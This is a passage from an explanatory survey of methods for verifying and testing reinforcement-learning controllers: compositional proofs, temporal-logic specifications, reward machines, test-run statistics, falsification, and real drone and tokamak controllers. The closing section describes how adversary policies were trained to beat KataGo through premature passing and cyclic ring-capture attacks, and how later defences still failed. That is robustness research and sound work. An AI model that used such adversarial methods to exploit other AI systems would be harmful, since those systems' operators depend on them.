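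More testing would solve this problem if the parts were good enough. Ten failures in 2,000 runs, a measured success rate of 0.995, would support a rate of about 0.99 for a part, and five such parts would meet the requirement. With Hoeffding's inequality, reaching the same conclusion from the same measured rate would take about 92,000 runs per part.

Testing the whole route is more efficient when engineers care about only one route. If the complete system succeeded in 285 of 300 runs, they could say with 95% confidence that its true success rate is at least about 0.92. This is higher than the 0.845 bound from testing the parts separately, and it takes a fifth as many runs, although each run is longer. Testing parts separately is less precise because each part has its own margin of error and the margins compound. But engineers can use the results for routes they have never run.

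Repeated testing makes the estimates even less reliable, as it does when engineers train and test several whole policies in turn. The program tests a part after each round of training, up to ten times, and can stop as soon as the results are good enough. Engineers would therefore need to run a fresh set of tests after training ends.

### The worst entry state

The theorem also requires each part to meet its minimum success rate from every entry state. Neary and colleagues start their test runs from randomly chosen entry states, so they measure only an average success rate.

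Suppose the warehouse robot can enter an aisle at any of 100 angles, and the aisle policy always succeeds from 99 of them and always fails from the other one. Testing from random angles would give a success rate of about 0.99, but the worst-case rate is zero. If the previous part of the task nearly always ends with the robot at the failing angle, the whole system will nearly always fail. More random tests would only measure the 0.99 more precisely.

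Engineers can test each entry state separately when there are only a few, as in the grid labyrinth. In the version with the ball, each part can start from infinitely many positions and speeds, so engineers need either a proof that covers all of them or a limit on how quickly the success rate can change from one state to the next.

Neary and colleagues acknowledge that their tests give only rough estimates of the worst case, particularly for the ball. They argue that the estimates were good enough for high-level decisions, since the program used them to choose the right parts to train, and that a better way of estimating would improve the method.

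The experiments support this reply for planning. If a poor estimate makes the program abandon a usable route, the system needs some extra training. But an estimate that is a few points too high could lead engineers to accept a system that misses its requirement. The published test procedure is too weak to support the guarantee that the theorem would otherwise provide for that decision.

*Risk-Sensitive Agent Compositions*, by Shabadi and Alur (2025), suggests a way to avoid the worst-case requirement. Their program runs the first part many times and uses the states where it finishes as the starting states for the next part, so the next part is tested from states the robot actually reaches. But the results apply only to that sequence of parts, so engineers can't freely reuse them elsewhere.

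Shabadi and Alur also divide the allowed risk differently. If five parts each fail at most 1% of the time, the chance that any of them fails is at most 5%, whether or not the failures are related. Their program searches for the best way to divide such a risk budget among the parts. In a task with eight parts in a row, it gave one part 23% of the budget and another part none.

In practice, when they asked for a safety level that the system would meet in 90% of runs, fresh tests usually showed that it met that level in about 91%. The mathematical guarantee is much weaker because it includes an error term that grows with the size of the task. For eight parts in a row, 10,000 samples, 100 budget levels and 95% confidence, that term is about 0.26, so the theorem guarantees only about 64%.

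### Proving the parts safe

Dividing the task can also help engineers who want a proof, because it limits how much overestimation builds up in reachability analysis over a long run. If they can prove that one part always ends inside a known exit region, they can start the analysis of the next part from that region.

Ivanov, Jothimurugan and colleagues (2021), in *Compositional Learning and Verification of Neural Network Controllers*, used this idea for a simulated racing car about which earlier work had proved only that it could take a single right turn safely. They divided tracks into five types of segment: straight, left, right, sharp left and sharp right. They trained a network for each type and verified two things:

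- From anywhere in a segment's entry region, the car reaches the exit region within a limited time without hitting a wall.
- The exit region of every segment leads into the entry region of any segment that might follow.

Together, these prove that the car can safely complete any finite track made from the five types, however long, including tracks that nobody has tested. By contrast, if 100 parts each succeed with a probability of exactly 0.99, whatever happened before, they all succeed only about 37% of the time.

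A separate network predicts which segment the car is in from the readings of a laser scanner with 1,081 beams, and it can be wrong. For instance, if the laser's range is too short to reach the corner, a sharp turn looks the same as a straight segment. Ivanov and colleagues therefore verified the complete controller, including what happens when the prediction is wrong. This deals with part of the problem that Neary and colleagues assume a mechanism will handle.

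The proof depends on a model of the car and its laser. *Case Study* (Ivanov, Carpenter and colleagues, 2020) had earlier compared verification results with the behaviour of a real car. In some settings similar to the modelled one, successful verification was a good sign that the real car would drive safely. The study also found patterns of laser faults that could help in training more robust policies.

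When the environment is random, a proof has to give a probability. In *Compositional Policy Learning in Stochastic Control Systems with Formal Guarantees*, Žikelić, Lechner and colleagues (2023) train each part together with a supermartingale, a function that proves a minimum probability of success from every entry state. This bound covers the worst entry state and has no sampling error, so it avoids both weaknesses of the tests by Neary and colleagues. The method requires a known model of the system and its noise.

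They tested the method on a task in which an agent crosses a grid of nine rooms while random noise disturbs its movements. A single policy for the whole route occasionally hit a wall, and the program could not prove any minimum success rate for it. After dividing the task, the program found a three-part route that it could verify.

The proven rates were low, though. Several bounds for individual parts were between 58% and 75%, and three parts at 75% would guarantee only 42% for the whole route. The policies may be much better than these bounds suggest, since the plotted runs of the three parts never reached an unsafe area. Žikelić and colleagues also derived a tighter formula for the bounds. In one example, it raised a guarantee from 99% to 99.87%. For five such parts in a row, that would raise the combined guarantee from 95.1% to 99.3%.

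### Contracts for teams of agents

An assume-guarantee contract specifies what a part may assume and what it must guarantee. *Assume/Guarantee Contracts for the Compositional Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning of Heterogeneous Teams* (Klukas and Neary, 2026) applies such contracts to groups of agents with different abilities. Each contract covers one or more steps of the team's task, with a time limit and a minimum success probability for each step. It also specifies how the agents coordinate and which step comes next. Any agent that can satisfy a contract may take it on.

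Their main example is a maze in which a king, a knight and a rook move as in chess. They must press coloured plates to open gates so that the king can reach a throne. The program first planned a route on which the king had to press a yellow plate and later reach the throne. After about 940,000 training steps, the king succeeded at pressing the plate only 1% of the time and at reaching the throne 55% of the time, so the program switched to another route. It later gave some of the king's work to the knight and the rook. By the end, every step on the new route had a measured success rate of at least 98%, and the three pieces completed the maze in a recorded run.

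Klukas and Neary define success by the worst entry state, as the 2021 theorem does, but they also estimate it from random starts. They state that these estimates are not certified lower bounds on the worst case. Each estimate uses 128 runs, while the maze contracts require success rates between 0.97 and 1. Even 128 successes in 128 runs would show with 99% confidence only that the rate is at least about 0.965, so no test result could have shown at that confidence level that a contract was satisfied.

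The contracts also assume that only one step is in progress at a time and that waiting agents don't interfere with working ones. In the maze, pieces can share a square, so a waiting rook never blocks the king. Warehouse robots can't share floor space, so a parked robot could block another and make the blocked robot's measured success rate useless.

### Who supplies the parts

All of these methods need someone to decide where one part ends and the next begins. Neary and colleagues say that the entry and exit conditions could come from existing engineering capabilities, a task designer or things in the environment. Dividing the task is easy in a labyrinth, which has rooms and doorways, or in a warehouse, which has aisles. It is harder to see where to divide walking over rough ground or holding a plasma steady.

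The choice of boundaries also affects performance. In the labyrinth with the ball, a part ends only when the ball is within half a metre of a chosen point and moving at no more than half a metre per second. The ball therefore has to slow down at every boundary, which it would not have to do under a single policy. Looser exit conditions would let it go faster, but the next part would then have to succeed from a wider range of starting speeds.

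Computers can do some of this work. Ivanov and colleagues choose the five segment types themselves, but a program proposes the entry and exit regions by looking for regions consistent with simulated runs, then passes them to the verifier. Žikelić and colleagues give their program a graph of possible parts, and it searches for a route it can verify. It could not verify the simplest route through the nine rooms, so an engineer who had picked that route by hand might have wrongly concluded that the task was too hard.

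The parts can also correspond to conditions in the environment instead of stages of the task. *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (2025) analyses an aircraft that uses a camera to follow the centre line of a taxiway. Its vision network makes different kinds of errors in bright and dark conditions, so the analysis treats 20 steps in each kind of light as a separate scenario and then combines the scenarios. Dividing the task this way still requires someone to know that lighting is the relevant condition.

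Klukas and Neary's program automatically divides a team's task into contracts, but people must first give it a diagram of the steps and a rule for recognising when each step has happened. Other researchers derive the parts from a requirement written in temporal logic or from a reward machine, a diagram that tracks progress through a task. With these methods, an engineer has to write down what the whole system should do, and the program works out which parts could achieve it.

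## The case for stating requirements in logic instead of rewards

Engineers who train a policy with a reward usually describe the task twice, once as a reward for the learner and once as a requirement for checking the result. The two descriptions can disagree, so some researchers propose writing the requirement once, in a formal language, and letting a program derive the reward from it. In *A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning*, Alur, Bansal and colleagues (2021) argue that logic is a more natural way to describe a whole course of behaviour, such as visiting several places in order while avoiding obstacles. A requirement written in logic also lets engineers check the finished policy independently of how it was trained.

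### From a sentence to a formula

The most common language for this is linear temporal logic (LTL), which describes how simple true-or-false facts change over time. Suppose the requirement for the warehouse robot is "Never enter the closed aisle, and pick up a bin and then go to the packing station." The engineers first choose three facts that a program can evaluate at every step:

- c: the robot is in the closed aisle.
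- b: the robot is holding a bin.
- p: the robot is at the packing station.

The sentence then becomes

G ¬c ∧ F (b ∧ F p)

| Symbols | Meaning |
|---|---|
| G | At every step from now on |
| ¬c | The robot is not in the closed aisle |
| ∧ | And |
| F | At some step, now or later |
| (b ∧ F p) | The robot is holding a bin, and at that step or a later one it is at the packing station |

LTL has two more operators for time, X ("at the next step") and U ("until"). For example, ¬p U b requires the robot to stay away from the packing station until it is holding a bin.

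Every run either satisfies the formula or violates it, and the goal of training is to find the policy most likely to satisfy it. The designer has no weights to choose, and a quick delivery cannot make up for a trip through the closed aisle.

Signal temporal logic extends LTL to measured quantities and time limits. Engineers can use it to require that the robot's speed stays at or below 0.3 metres per second for the next 60 seconds. Manganaris and colleagues explain that the logic also scores each run by the margin by which it meets or breaks the requirement. If the robot's highest speed during that time is 0.25 metres per second, the score is 0.05, and if it is 0.32, the score is −0.02. The score depends only on the worst moment, so driving slowly the rest of the time does not offset a moment of speeding, whereas it could in a weighted sum.

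### The automaton and the product

A program can translate any LTL formula into an automaton, a small machine that tracks progress through the requirement. The automaton for the warehouse formula has four states:

| State | What has happened so far | What changes the state |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The robot has not held a bin | b leads to state 2, c to state 4 |
| 2 | The robot has held a bin | p leads to state 3, c to state 4 |
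| 3 | The robot has since reached the packing station | c leads to state 4 |
| 4 | The robot has entered the closed aisle | Nothing |

A run satisfies the formula if the automaton reaches state 3 and stays there. Some requirements never finish, such as patrolling two offices forever. For these, a run satisfies the formula if the automaton keeps returning to a certain state.

The next step, called the product construction, combines the automaton with the environment. Each state of the product pairs the robot's situation with the automaton's state. With 1,000 possible situations, the product has up to 4,000 states. Whenever the robot moves, the program evaluates c, b and p in the new situation and looks up the automaton's next state. This doesn't require the transition probabilities, so it works with model-free learning.

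The policy takes both halves of the pair as input, which gives it the memory it needs for requirements that depend on earlier events, such as always passing people on the same side.

Finally, the program attaches rewards to the product, such as 1 for entering state 3, and runs a standard learning algorithm. The product also helps with verification, because it reduces a requirement about a long sequence of events to "reach state 3 and never enter state 4". Reachability tools and certificates can in principle handle requirements in that form, but they still need a model of the environment.

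### Reward machines

A reward machine is an automaton that outputs rewards. In *Reward Machines*, Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues (2020) point out that people write reward functions as programs, but the learner normally receives only the resulting numbers. If the learner also has access to the program's structure, it can learn from less experience.

One of their examples is a robot that has to bring coffee to an office without stepping on any decorations:

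| Current state | Event | Next state | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| No coffee | Gets coffee | Has coffee | 0 |
| No coffee | Steps on a decoration | End | 0 |
| Has coffee | Reaches the office | End | 1 |
| Has coffee | Steps on a decoration | End | 0 |

Suppose the robot wanders into the office before it has any coffee. An ordinary learner gets no reward and learns only that this is a poor way to find coffee. But the robot would have moved the same way if it had been carrying coffee, and under the machine's rules it would then have earned a reward of 1. So after every real step, the program works out the reward and next machine state for each possible machine state, and adds all of these examples to the training data. By the time the robot finds coffee, it may already know the way to the office.

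Toro Icarte and colleagues tested this on a simulated cheetah-like robot with six joints. The robot had 1,000 steps to run back and forth between two points, and it received a reward of 1,000 for each lap, minus a small penalty for using force. With the extra examples, the robot averaged about nine laps by the end of training. A second method, which trains a separate policy for each change of machine state, reached about six laps because the robot ran at full speed to each point and overshot it. DDPG on the product without the extra examples did no better than random after 30 million steps and more than three days of computing.

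The extra examples help only when some of them contain a reward the robot would otherwise have missed. In another task, the robot had to run past a series of markers to a distant one and was rewarded only at the end. The method with separate policies did best there, while the method with extra examples was unreliable.

Reward machines make the structure of a task easy to read, but someone still has to choose the reward values. The cheetah's reward has a force penalty that is not part of the task. A reward machine also has a fixed number of states, so it cannot keep an unlimited count, such as how many times the robot has visited a room.

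### Learning a policy for each part of a formula

*Compositional Reinforcement Learning from Logical Specifications* (Jothimurugan, Bansal and colleagues, 2021) uses the requirement to divide the task into parts. Its method, DiRL, takes specifications written in SpectRL, a small language with expressions for reaching a region, staying safe on the way, doing tasks in sequence, and choosing between alternatives. For example, a specification can require an agent to go to room 1 or room 2, then to room 3, and avoid an obstacle throughout.

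The program turns the specification into a graph whose nodes are regions and whose edges are subtasks. It then proceeds as follows:

1. It trains a policy for each edge that leaves the starting region, and estimates each policy's success probability P from test runs.
2. It gives each edge a cost of −log P. Adding these costs corresponds to multiplying the probabilities, so the cheapest route is the one most likely to succeed.
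3. It moves to the unexplored region with the cheapest route from the start, and trains policies for the edges that leave it. Training begins from the states in which the earlier policies actually arrive.
4. It repeats the third step until the next region to explore is one that completes the task.

Suppose the robot reaches room 1 with probability 0.90 and room 2 with probability 0.99. The edge weights are 0.105 and 0.010, so the program explores room 2 first. If a wall separates room 2 from room 3, the policy for that edge fails and the edge's weight becomes very high. The program then tries room 1. If the policy from there succeeds with probability 0.95, the whole route succeeds with probability at least 0.90 × 0.95 = 0.855.

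Like Shabadi and Alur's method, DiRL avoids the worst-case requirement in Neary and colleagues' theorem, but its estimates apply only to the route it tested.

Jothimurugan and colleagues tested DiRL in a simulated building with 16 rooms, using five specifications of increasing length. None of the existing methods they compared, including two based on reward machines, learned good policies for specifications longer than the second. DiRL learned good policies for all five, and its training steps grew roughly in proportion to the number of edges. The method assumes that the program can restart from any state it has already visited, which usually means training in a simulator.

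### Why no fixed amount of experience is enough

Ideally, a learning algorithm would guarantee that after a certain number of steps, its policy is probably close to the best possible one. Algorithms with this guarantee exist for discounted rewards, but Yang, Littman and Carbin (2021) proved in *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives* that none exists for most LTL formulas.

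A version of their main example shows why. A robot must get through a gate with two buttons. Each press of the correct button opens the gate with probability p, and each press of the other jams it permanently with probability p. Otherwise nothing happens. The requirement, F open, is that the gate eventually opens, with no deadline. A policy that always presses the correct button succeeds with probability 1, and one that always presses the other button never succeeds.

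During training, the robot can reset the gate and try again. As soon as it sees the gate open or jam, it knows which button is which. Until then it can only guess. The chance of seeing neither in N presses is (1 − p)^N, which gives these figures for 10,000 presses:

| p | Chance that nothing happens | Highest chance of learning the right button that any method can guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.005% | 99.998% |
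| 0.0001 | 37% | 82% |
| 0.00001 | 90% | 55% |
| 0.000001 | 99% | 50.5% |

To keep the chance of learning the wrong button below δ, the number of presses has to be at least

N ≥ log(2δ) / log(1 − p)

With δ = 0.05, the robot needs about 2,300 presses if p = 0.001 and 2.3 million if p = 0.000001. The robot does not know p, so no number of presses chosen in advance is enough for every gate.

Yang and colleagues extend this argument to every formula whose truth cannot be determined in a fixed number of steps. The result also covers algorithms that learn a model, and even those that can try any action in any state. When they ran several published algorithms on environments of this kind, the number of samples needed to learn a good policy rose steeply as p fell.

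Alur and colleagues independently proved a similar result for requirements of the form "always stay safe". Suppose the warehouse robot can wait in either of two parking bays. One is perfectly safe, and the other has a one-in-a-million chance of a collision at each step. At ten steps per second, a robot in the second bay has a 42% chance of getting through a day without a collision and a 0.2% chance of getting through a week. Yet 10,000 steps of training in each bay would probably show no difference.

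They also show that an arbitrarily small error in the transition probabilities can change which policy appears best. In their example, the policy that is best under the slightly wrong probabilities is certain to violate the requirement under the true ones.

These theorems limit the guarantees an algorithm can have when it learns from samples, but they do not rule out verifying a particular policy afterwards. With a sound model of the environment, a barrier function can prove that a policy always stays safe.

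### Deadlines, discounting and prior knowledge

The simplest way around the theorems is to add a deadline. Suppose the robot has to open the gate within 100 presses. If p is one in a million, even the correct button succeeds only 0.01% of the time, so choosing the wrong one makes almost no difference. If p is large enough to matter, the robot will probably find the correct button during training. Whatever p is, about 4,500 training presses give the robot a 95% chance of learning a policy whose success rate is within five percentage points of the best. Most engineering tasks have a natural deadline, and Neary and colleagues' subtask specifications already include one. The requirement "never hit a person" has no deadline, but engineers can replace it with a limit on the risk per trip or per year of operation.

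Discounting also makes the distant future count for less, but it can change which policy is best. Suppose the robot gets a reward of 1 for reaching its goal. A shortcut takes 10 steps and succeeds 90% of the time, while a longer route takes 40 steps and always succeeds. The logical requirement "eventually reach the goal" favours the longer route. With γ = 0.99, the expected returns are:

Shortcut: 0.9 × 0.99¹⁰ ≈ 0.81

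Longer route: 0.99⁴⁰ ≈ 0.67

With γ = 0.999 they are 0.89 and 0.96, so the longer route scores higher. Raising γ works here, but how high it must be depends on the routes. Alur and colleagues proved that no discounted reward, even one that can depend on the entire past, yields the right policy for "eventually reach the goal" in every environment.

This weakens the claim that engineers can write the requirement once and derive the reward automatically. Several published translations from LTL to rewards are correct if a setting such as γ is high enough, but how high depends on unknown transition probabilities. Translations can also contain mistakes. *Computably Continuous Reinforcement-Learning Objectives are PAC-learnable* (2023) reports that other researchers later found counterexamples to what was probably the first translation for model-free learning. Engineers therefore still have to check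 the trained policy against the original formula.

A third option is to use prior knowledge. If engineers know that p is at least 0.001, about 2,300 presses are enough for the gate. Yang and colleagues point to an existing algorithm that gives a guarantee if it is given the smallest transition probability in the environment. Assuming a minimum probability may be reasonable for a gate with a known mechanism, but it is hard to justify for rare accidents. Other algorithms output how far their policy might be from the best one, which in the worst case is the maximum possible distance.

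### Refining a specification automatically

A specification can be correct and still give the learner too little guidance. Ambadkar, Žikelić and Verma (2025), in *Automating the Refinement of Reinforcement Learning Specifications*, present a program called AutoSpec that tries to fix this. When the policy for one edge of a SpectRL graph fails too often, AutoSpec looks at where its runs succeeded and failed, then changes that part of the specification. The researchers tested each kind of change in a small building designed to need it:

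| Problem | Change | Success before | Success after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part of the target region is a trap | Keep only the part that successful runs reached | 15% | 85% |
| The shortest path goes through a dangerous gap | Add the area where runs failed to the places to avoid | 30% | 75% |
| The route is too long to learn at once | Add a waypoint halfway | 20% | 90% |
| The goal is out of reach from some starting states | Keep only the starting states that led to success | 40% | 80% |

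AutoSpec can also add a detour through another region when the direct path is blocked.

Ambadkar and colleagues proved that any run that satisfies the refined specification also satisfies the original. The program can therefore make the task stricter, but it cannot drop a requirement. It may rule out some acceptable behaviour, and it may fail to find a useful refinement even if one exists. Any program with the same guarantee has the second limitation, because whether a policy meets even a simple reachability requirement is undecidable for some systems.

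In randomly generated buildings with 100 rooms, AutoSpec raised DiRL's success rate from about 20% to about 60%, while the average computing time rose from about 240 to 390 seconds. The new success rate is still far below the 99% that the researchers set as the target for each edge. AutoSpec also needs some successful runs to learn from, so it could not help another algorithm that spread its training over all the edges at once and had no successes on several of them.

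### Letting a language model write the first draft

Writing formulas takes training, so researchers have also tried having language models write them. *Reward Shaping and Action Masking for Compositional Tasks* (Potteiger, Samaddar and colleagues, 2026) does this with behaviour trees, diagrams that specify what a robot should try next and what to do if an earlier step comes undone. GPT-5 divides the task into subtasks. For each one, it writes a formula for when the subtask is complete, a formula for when the robot is near the relevant object, and lists of the actions the robot may use. The tree then supplies rewards and blocks irrelevant actions during training.

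Before training starts, a solver called Z3 checks the formulas against a symbolic model of the environment. Among other things, it checks that:

- whenever the whole task is complete, each subtask was complete at some point;
- the robot was near the object just before it completed the subtask;
- the formulas are not trivial, meaning that there are runs in which they never become true;
- the robot can finish the task with every subtask still complete.

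If a check fails, the program sends the language model a description of the problem, often with a counterexample, and prompts it for a correction. In one task, the robot had to open a door, and GPT-5 defined the subtask as complete when the door's state was "open". But when the robot stood in the doorway, the environment recorded the door as hidden, so the subtask no longer counted as complete. Z3 detected this, and GPT-5 added the missing case. All the correct formulas passed their checks in under ten minutes.

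In the hardest task, where a robot has to find a key in one of six rooms and unlock a door, policies trained with the full method succeeded at least 80% of the time on average. Without the restrictions on actions, the success rate was at most 70%, and when the only reward was for finishing the task, it was close to zero.

The solver checks the formulas used for training, not the trained policy, which can still fail one time in five. Its results also cover only runs up to a fixed length in the symbolic model, which matches the grid environments exactly but simplifies the simulated robot arm. And people supply the formula for completing the whole task, so if it is wrong, the checks will help the language model write subtasks for the wrong goal.

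### When the formula is wrong

A formal specification can be wrong or incomplete, just as a reward can. For example, the warehouse robot's formula, G ¬c ∧ F (b ∧ F p), requires the robot to hold a bin at some point and to be at the packing station then or later. It does not require the robot to still have the bin when it arrives, so a robot that drops the bin on the way can satisfy the formula. The engineers should have written G ¬c ∧ F (b ∧ p).

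Small slips in notation can also change a formula's meaning. Manganaris and colleagues give the example of an office robot that must never enter the conference room while it is busy. In the notation used here, the printed formula is G busy ⇒ ¬conference, where ⇒ means "implies". By the usual convention, G applies only to "busy", so a program would interpret the formula as "If the room is busy forever, the robot is not in it at the first step". This would allow the robot to enter during a later meeting. The caption makes the intended meaning clear, and adding brackets gives the correct formula, G (busy ⇒ ¬conference).

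Supporters of formal specifications reply that engineers can find such errors by inspection, before training anything. A program can list short runs that satisfy the warehouse formula, and an engineer who sees the robot arrive without its bin will notice the problem. A mistake in a reward often stays hidden until a trained policy exploits it, and a different policy trained on the same reward might not exploit it. The reply is convincing for errors like these two but weaker for requirements that nobody thought of. If the engineers forgot about forklifts, no symbol in the formula refers to them, and the listed runs may not include them either.

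Engineers need a precise requirement even if they don't use it for training, because they cannot verify a policy without one. If they write it as a logical formula, they can reuse it to guide training or build a run-time guard with little extra specification work. Rewards remain useful for preferences that have no natural threshold, such as using less energy.

The most serious practical difficulty may be that all of these methods assume a program can tell at every step whether facts such as "the robot is holding a bin" are true. That is easy in a grid world, but in a warehouse, "a person is in the aisle" probably depends on a neural network that interprets camera images. If the network misses someone, the automaton records that the requirement is still being met while the robot drives toward that person.

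## The case for testing policies and guarding them in operation

Learned controllers have flown racing drones and held fusion plasmas in place without anyone proving that they would work. Their designers trained a policy in a simulator, tried it on the real machine and measured the results. Engineers who work this way can use whichever policy performs best, however large the network is. They test it to find out how often it fails, and use a separate guard to block failures that would do serious harm.

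### Two controllers that worked on real machines

*Champion-level drone racing using deep reinforcement learning* (Kaufmann, Bauersfeld and colleagues, 2023) describes Swift, a system that flies a racing drone using only the sensors and computer on board. One part estimates the drone's position and speed from camera images and motion sensors. The other part is the policy, a small neural network that turns those estimates into flight commands. The policy learned in a simulator through model-free reinforcement learning.

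Policies trained only in simulation tend to fly real drones badly. The researchers therefore recorded real flights and measured how much the drone's motion and the errors in its position estimates differed from the simulation. They added these differences to the simulator and trained the policy further.

Swift then raced three human champions over three laps of a 75-metre track with seven gates. Each pilot had a week to practise.

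| Opponent | Races | Swift's wins |
|---|---|---|
| Alex Vanover | 9 | 5 |
| Thomas Bitmatta | 7 | 4 |
| Marvin Schaepper | 9 | 6 |

Swift also flew the fastest race, beating the best human time by half a second. Kaufmann and colleagues compared it with traditional controllers that plan a path using a model of the drone. These controllers did as well as Swift or better in idealized simulations, but their performance collapsed when the model's assumptions no longer held. This is a good argument for testing on real machines, because a proof about one of those controllers could have rested on the same assumptions.

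The record is less impressive as evidence of safety. Swift lost 8 of its 25 races because of collisions, four with a gate and four with the opponent, and lost two more because it was slower. That collision rate is acceptable in a sport where human pilots crash too. Swift was also not trained to recover from a crash, and it can fail if the lighting changes how the track looks.

Researchers have continued to improve racing drones. *MonoRace* (2026) reports victories over human racers on a course with eleven gates. In *Superhuman Safe and Agile Racing through Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the policy's best lap took 5.10 seconds, against 5.19 for a champion-level pilot, although the drone got its position from 42 cameras around the arena. The policies in *Agile Flight Emerges from Multi-Agent Competitive Racing* (2025) learned in simulation from a reward for winning, with no separate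 reward for flying fast, and then flew real drones without further training.

These successes don't show that one network can safely do everything. *SkyDreamer* (2025) points out that the earlier champion-level systems were divided into modules, as Swift is, rather than end-to-end policies. *On Your Own* (2025) still lists safety and reliable position estimates at extreme speeds among the open problems of drone racing.

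The other case is the tokamak controller of Degrave and colleagues, which went from the simulator to the real machine without retraining. In its first test, which lasted about a second, the typical error was 0.62 kiloamperes in the plasma's current and 0.75 centimetres in its outline, well within the researchers' targets of 5 kiloamperes and 2 centimetres. The same method produced controllers for several other plasma shapes, and one that kept two separate plasmas in the vessel for 200 milliseconds, the full length of the experiment. Subbotin and colleagues have since used reinforcement learning to control the plasma in another tokamak, DIII-D.

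Degrave and colleagues used a conventional controller to start each plasma and hand over control to the learned policy at a fixed time. They also ran a simple check of repeatability by using the same policy in two experiments, and it performed similarly in both. They leave a mathematical analysis of the policy's robustness to future work. Two similar runs are encouraging, but they are too few to put a useful limit on how often the policy would fail in a thousand runs.

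### How many test runs a claim needs

Suppose the warehouse robot must have a serious failure in fewer than 1 in 10,000 runs. The same calculation that gave 300 runs for a failure rate of 1% shows how many independent runs without a failure, n, the engineers need for 95% confidence:

(1 − 0.0001)ⁿ ≤ 0.05

n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(0.9999) ≈ 30,000

The number of runs needed is about 3/p, where p is the failure rate in the claim. If each run takes ten minutes, 30,000 runs would take one robot about seven months running continuously, or 20 robots about ten days.

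A plan that tolerates a few failures needs more runs:

| Failures allowed | Runs needed for the same claim |
|---|---|
| 0 | 30,000 |
| 1 | 47,400 |
| 2 | 63,000 |
| 3 | 77,500 |

The engineers have to choose a row before they start the test, because extending it after each failure gives a bad policy several chances to pass.

A good policy can also fail the test. A policy with a true failure rate of 1 in 20,000 comfortably meets the requirement but has only a 22% chance of completing 30,000 runs without a failure. At a rate of 1 in 100,000, the chance is 74%. So a policy has to be roughly ten times better than the requirement before engineers can expect to show that it meets it.

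The count restarts whenever engineers retrain the policy, so a team that releases monthly updates would need 30,000 new runs a month.

The runs also have to be independent and resemble the conditions in which the robot will work. If the robot skids into shelves only when the floor is wet, 30,000 runs during a dry month will not reveal the problem.

Simulators can supply the runs much faster, but they may be least reliable for the failures that matter most. In *MonoRace*, simulated lap times closely matched real ones, but simulated crash rates were less accurate. Errors in the drone's camera-based position estimates occasionally caused crashes, and the simulator did not reproduce those errors accurately.

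Some requirements are far too strict to verify by testing alone. Commercial aviation calls a failure "extremely improbable" if its probability is about one in a billion per flight hour, according to *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021). Demonstrating that rate by testing would take three billion flight hours without a failure. A fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying day and night would need more than 340 years to accumulate those hours.

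### Searching for rare failures

Engineers can find failures sooner by searching for them than by waiting for them. Manganaris and colleagues describe falsification, a search for an input that makes the system violate its requirement. For the warehouse robot, a program could vary the robot's starting position, the floor's friction and a person's path in the simulator. After each run, it would record how close the robot came to the person and adjust the settings to bring them closer in the next run.

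A search of this kind is good at finding faults, but finding none does not guarantee that the policy has none. It also does not measure how often the policy would fail in normal use, because it deliberately creates unusual conditions.

Importance sampling can recover the failure rate if the engineers know how common those conditions are. Suppose the floor is dusty in 1 run in 100 and, independently, a person steps out of a doorway in front of the robot in 1 run in 100. Both happen in 1 run in 10,000. If the robot hits the person in half of those runs and never fails otherwise, its overall failure rate is 1 in 20,000.

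With ordinary testing, the engineers would see an average of one collision in every 20,000 runs. To estimate the collision rate with a relative standard error of 5%, they would need about 400 collisions, or 8 million runs. If they simulated only runs with both dust and a person, about half would end in a collision, and 400 runs would give the same precision. They would then multiply the measured rate by 1/10,000, the probability of those conditions, to get the overall rate.

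The saving depends on knowing which conditions cause failures. If the robot also fails when two people approach from opposite sides, those 400 runs miss those failures and the estimate is too low. The engineers therefore have to keep testing ordinary conditions.

Engineers can use earlier versions of the policy to choose test conditions, since a half-trained policy fails much more often. They can train a classifier on the situations in which those versions failed, then test the final policy in the situations that the classifier rates as most dangerous. This works as long as the final policy shares some of the earlier versions' weaknesses, but it would miss a fault that appeared only late in training.

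### Opponents that beat superhuman Go programs

The most striking result of a search for failures comes from the board game Go. KataGo, the strongest Go program with public code, learned mainly by playing against itself and is far stronger than people in ordinary play. In July 2026 the world's top-ranked player, Shin Jin-seo, beat it two games to one with a two-stone head start. 观察者网's *受让两子，世界排名第一韩国棋手赢了AI* (2026) describes the win as a surprise, since most experts had thought winning even one game would be a success.

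Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a program, called the adversary, solely to beat KataGo. The adversary played many games against a fixed copy of KataGo and learned only from its own moves. When it looked ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. It had no other advantage and, like any other player, could only place stones or pass.

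The first adversary won by getting KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead on points. It beat KataGo's network in 99.9% of games when the network played without looking ahead. The researchers then added a fixed rule that stopped KataGo from passing while a pass could still change the result, and trained a new adversary against the protected version.

The new adversary used a different method, the cyclic attack, in which it lured KataGo into forming a large ring of connected stones and then captured the whole ring. Against the protected version, it won all 1,048 games when KataGo played without look-ahead. It won 1,007 of 1,052 games when KataGo examined 4,096 positions before each move, which makes KataGo much stronger than the best human players. The adversary won 72% of games against the original version even when KataGo examined 10 million positions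 per move. Training the adversary took less than 14% of the computation used to train KataGo.

The adversary loses to amateur Go players, but human experts can copy its method and beat KataGo without a computer's help. According to *Adversarial policies in Go*, a website about the research, cyclic attacks also work against five other top programs.

In Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, many of the same researchers tested three defences. KataGo's developers had already begun to include positions from the cyclic attack in its training. Tseng and colleagues also put a copy of KataGo through nine rounds in which it learned to beat the latest adversary and the adversary then learned to beat it again. Both defences worked against the attacks that KataGo had trained on, but new adversaries still won:

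| Defence | New attack | Positions examined per move | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on attack positions, December 2023 version | Cyclic | 4,096 | 65% |
| Training on attack positions, December 2023 version | "Gift" of two stones | 512 | 91% |
| Training on attack positions, May 2024 version | Cyclic, with a larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Cyclic, from the last round | 65,536 | 42% |
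| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Cyclic, from a separately trained adversary | 512 | 81% |

The researchers put the threshold for superhuman play at about 64 positions per move, so KataGo was above it in every row. The last adversary used less than 5% of the computation spent on the program it beat. The third defence replaced KataGo's type of neural network with a vision transformer, but cyclic attacks beat that too. Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play is the cause, since a program may seldom meet opponents in self-play that play very differently from itself.

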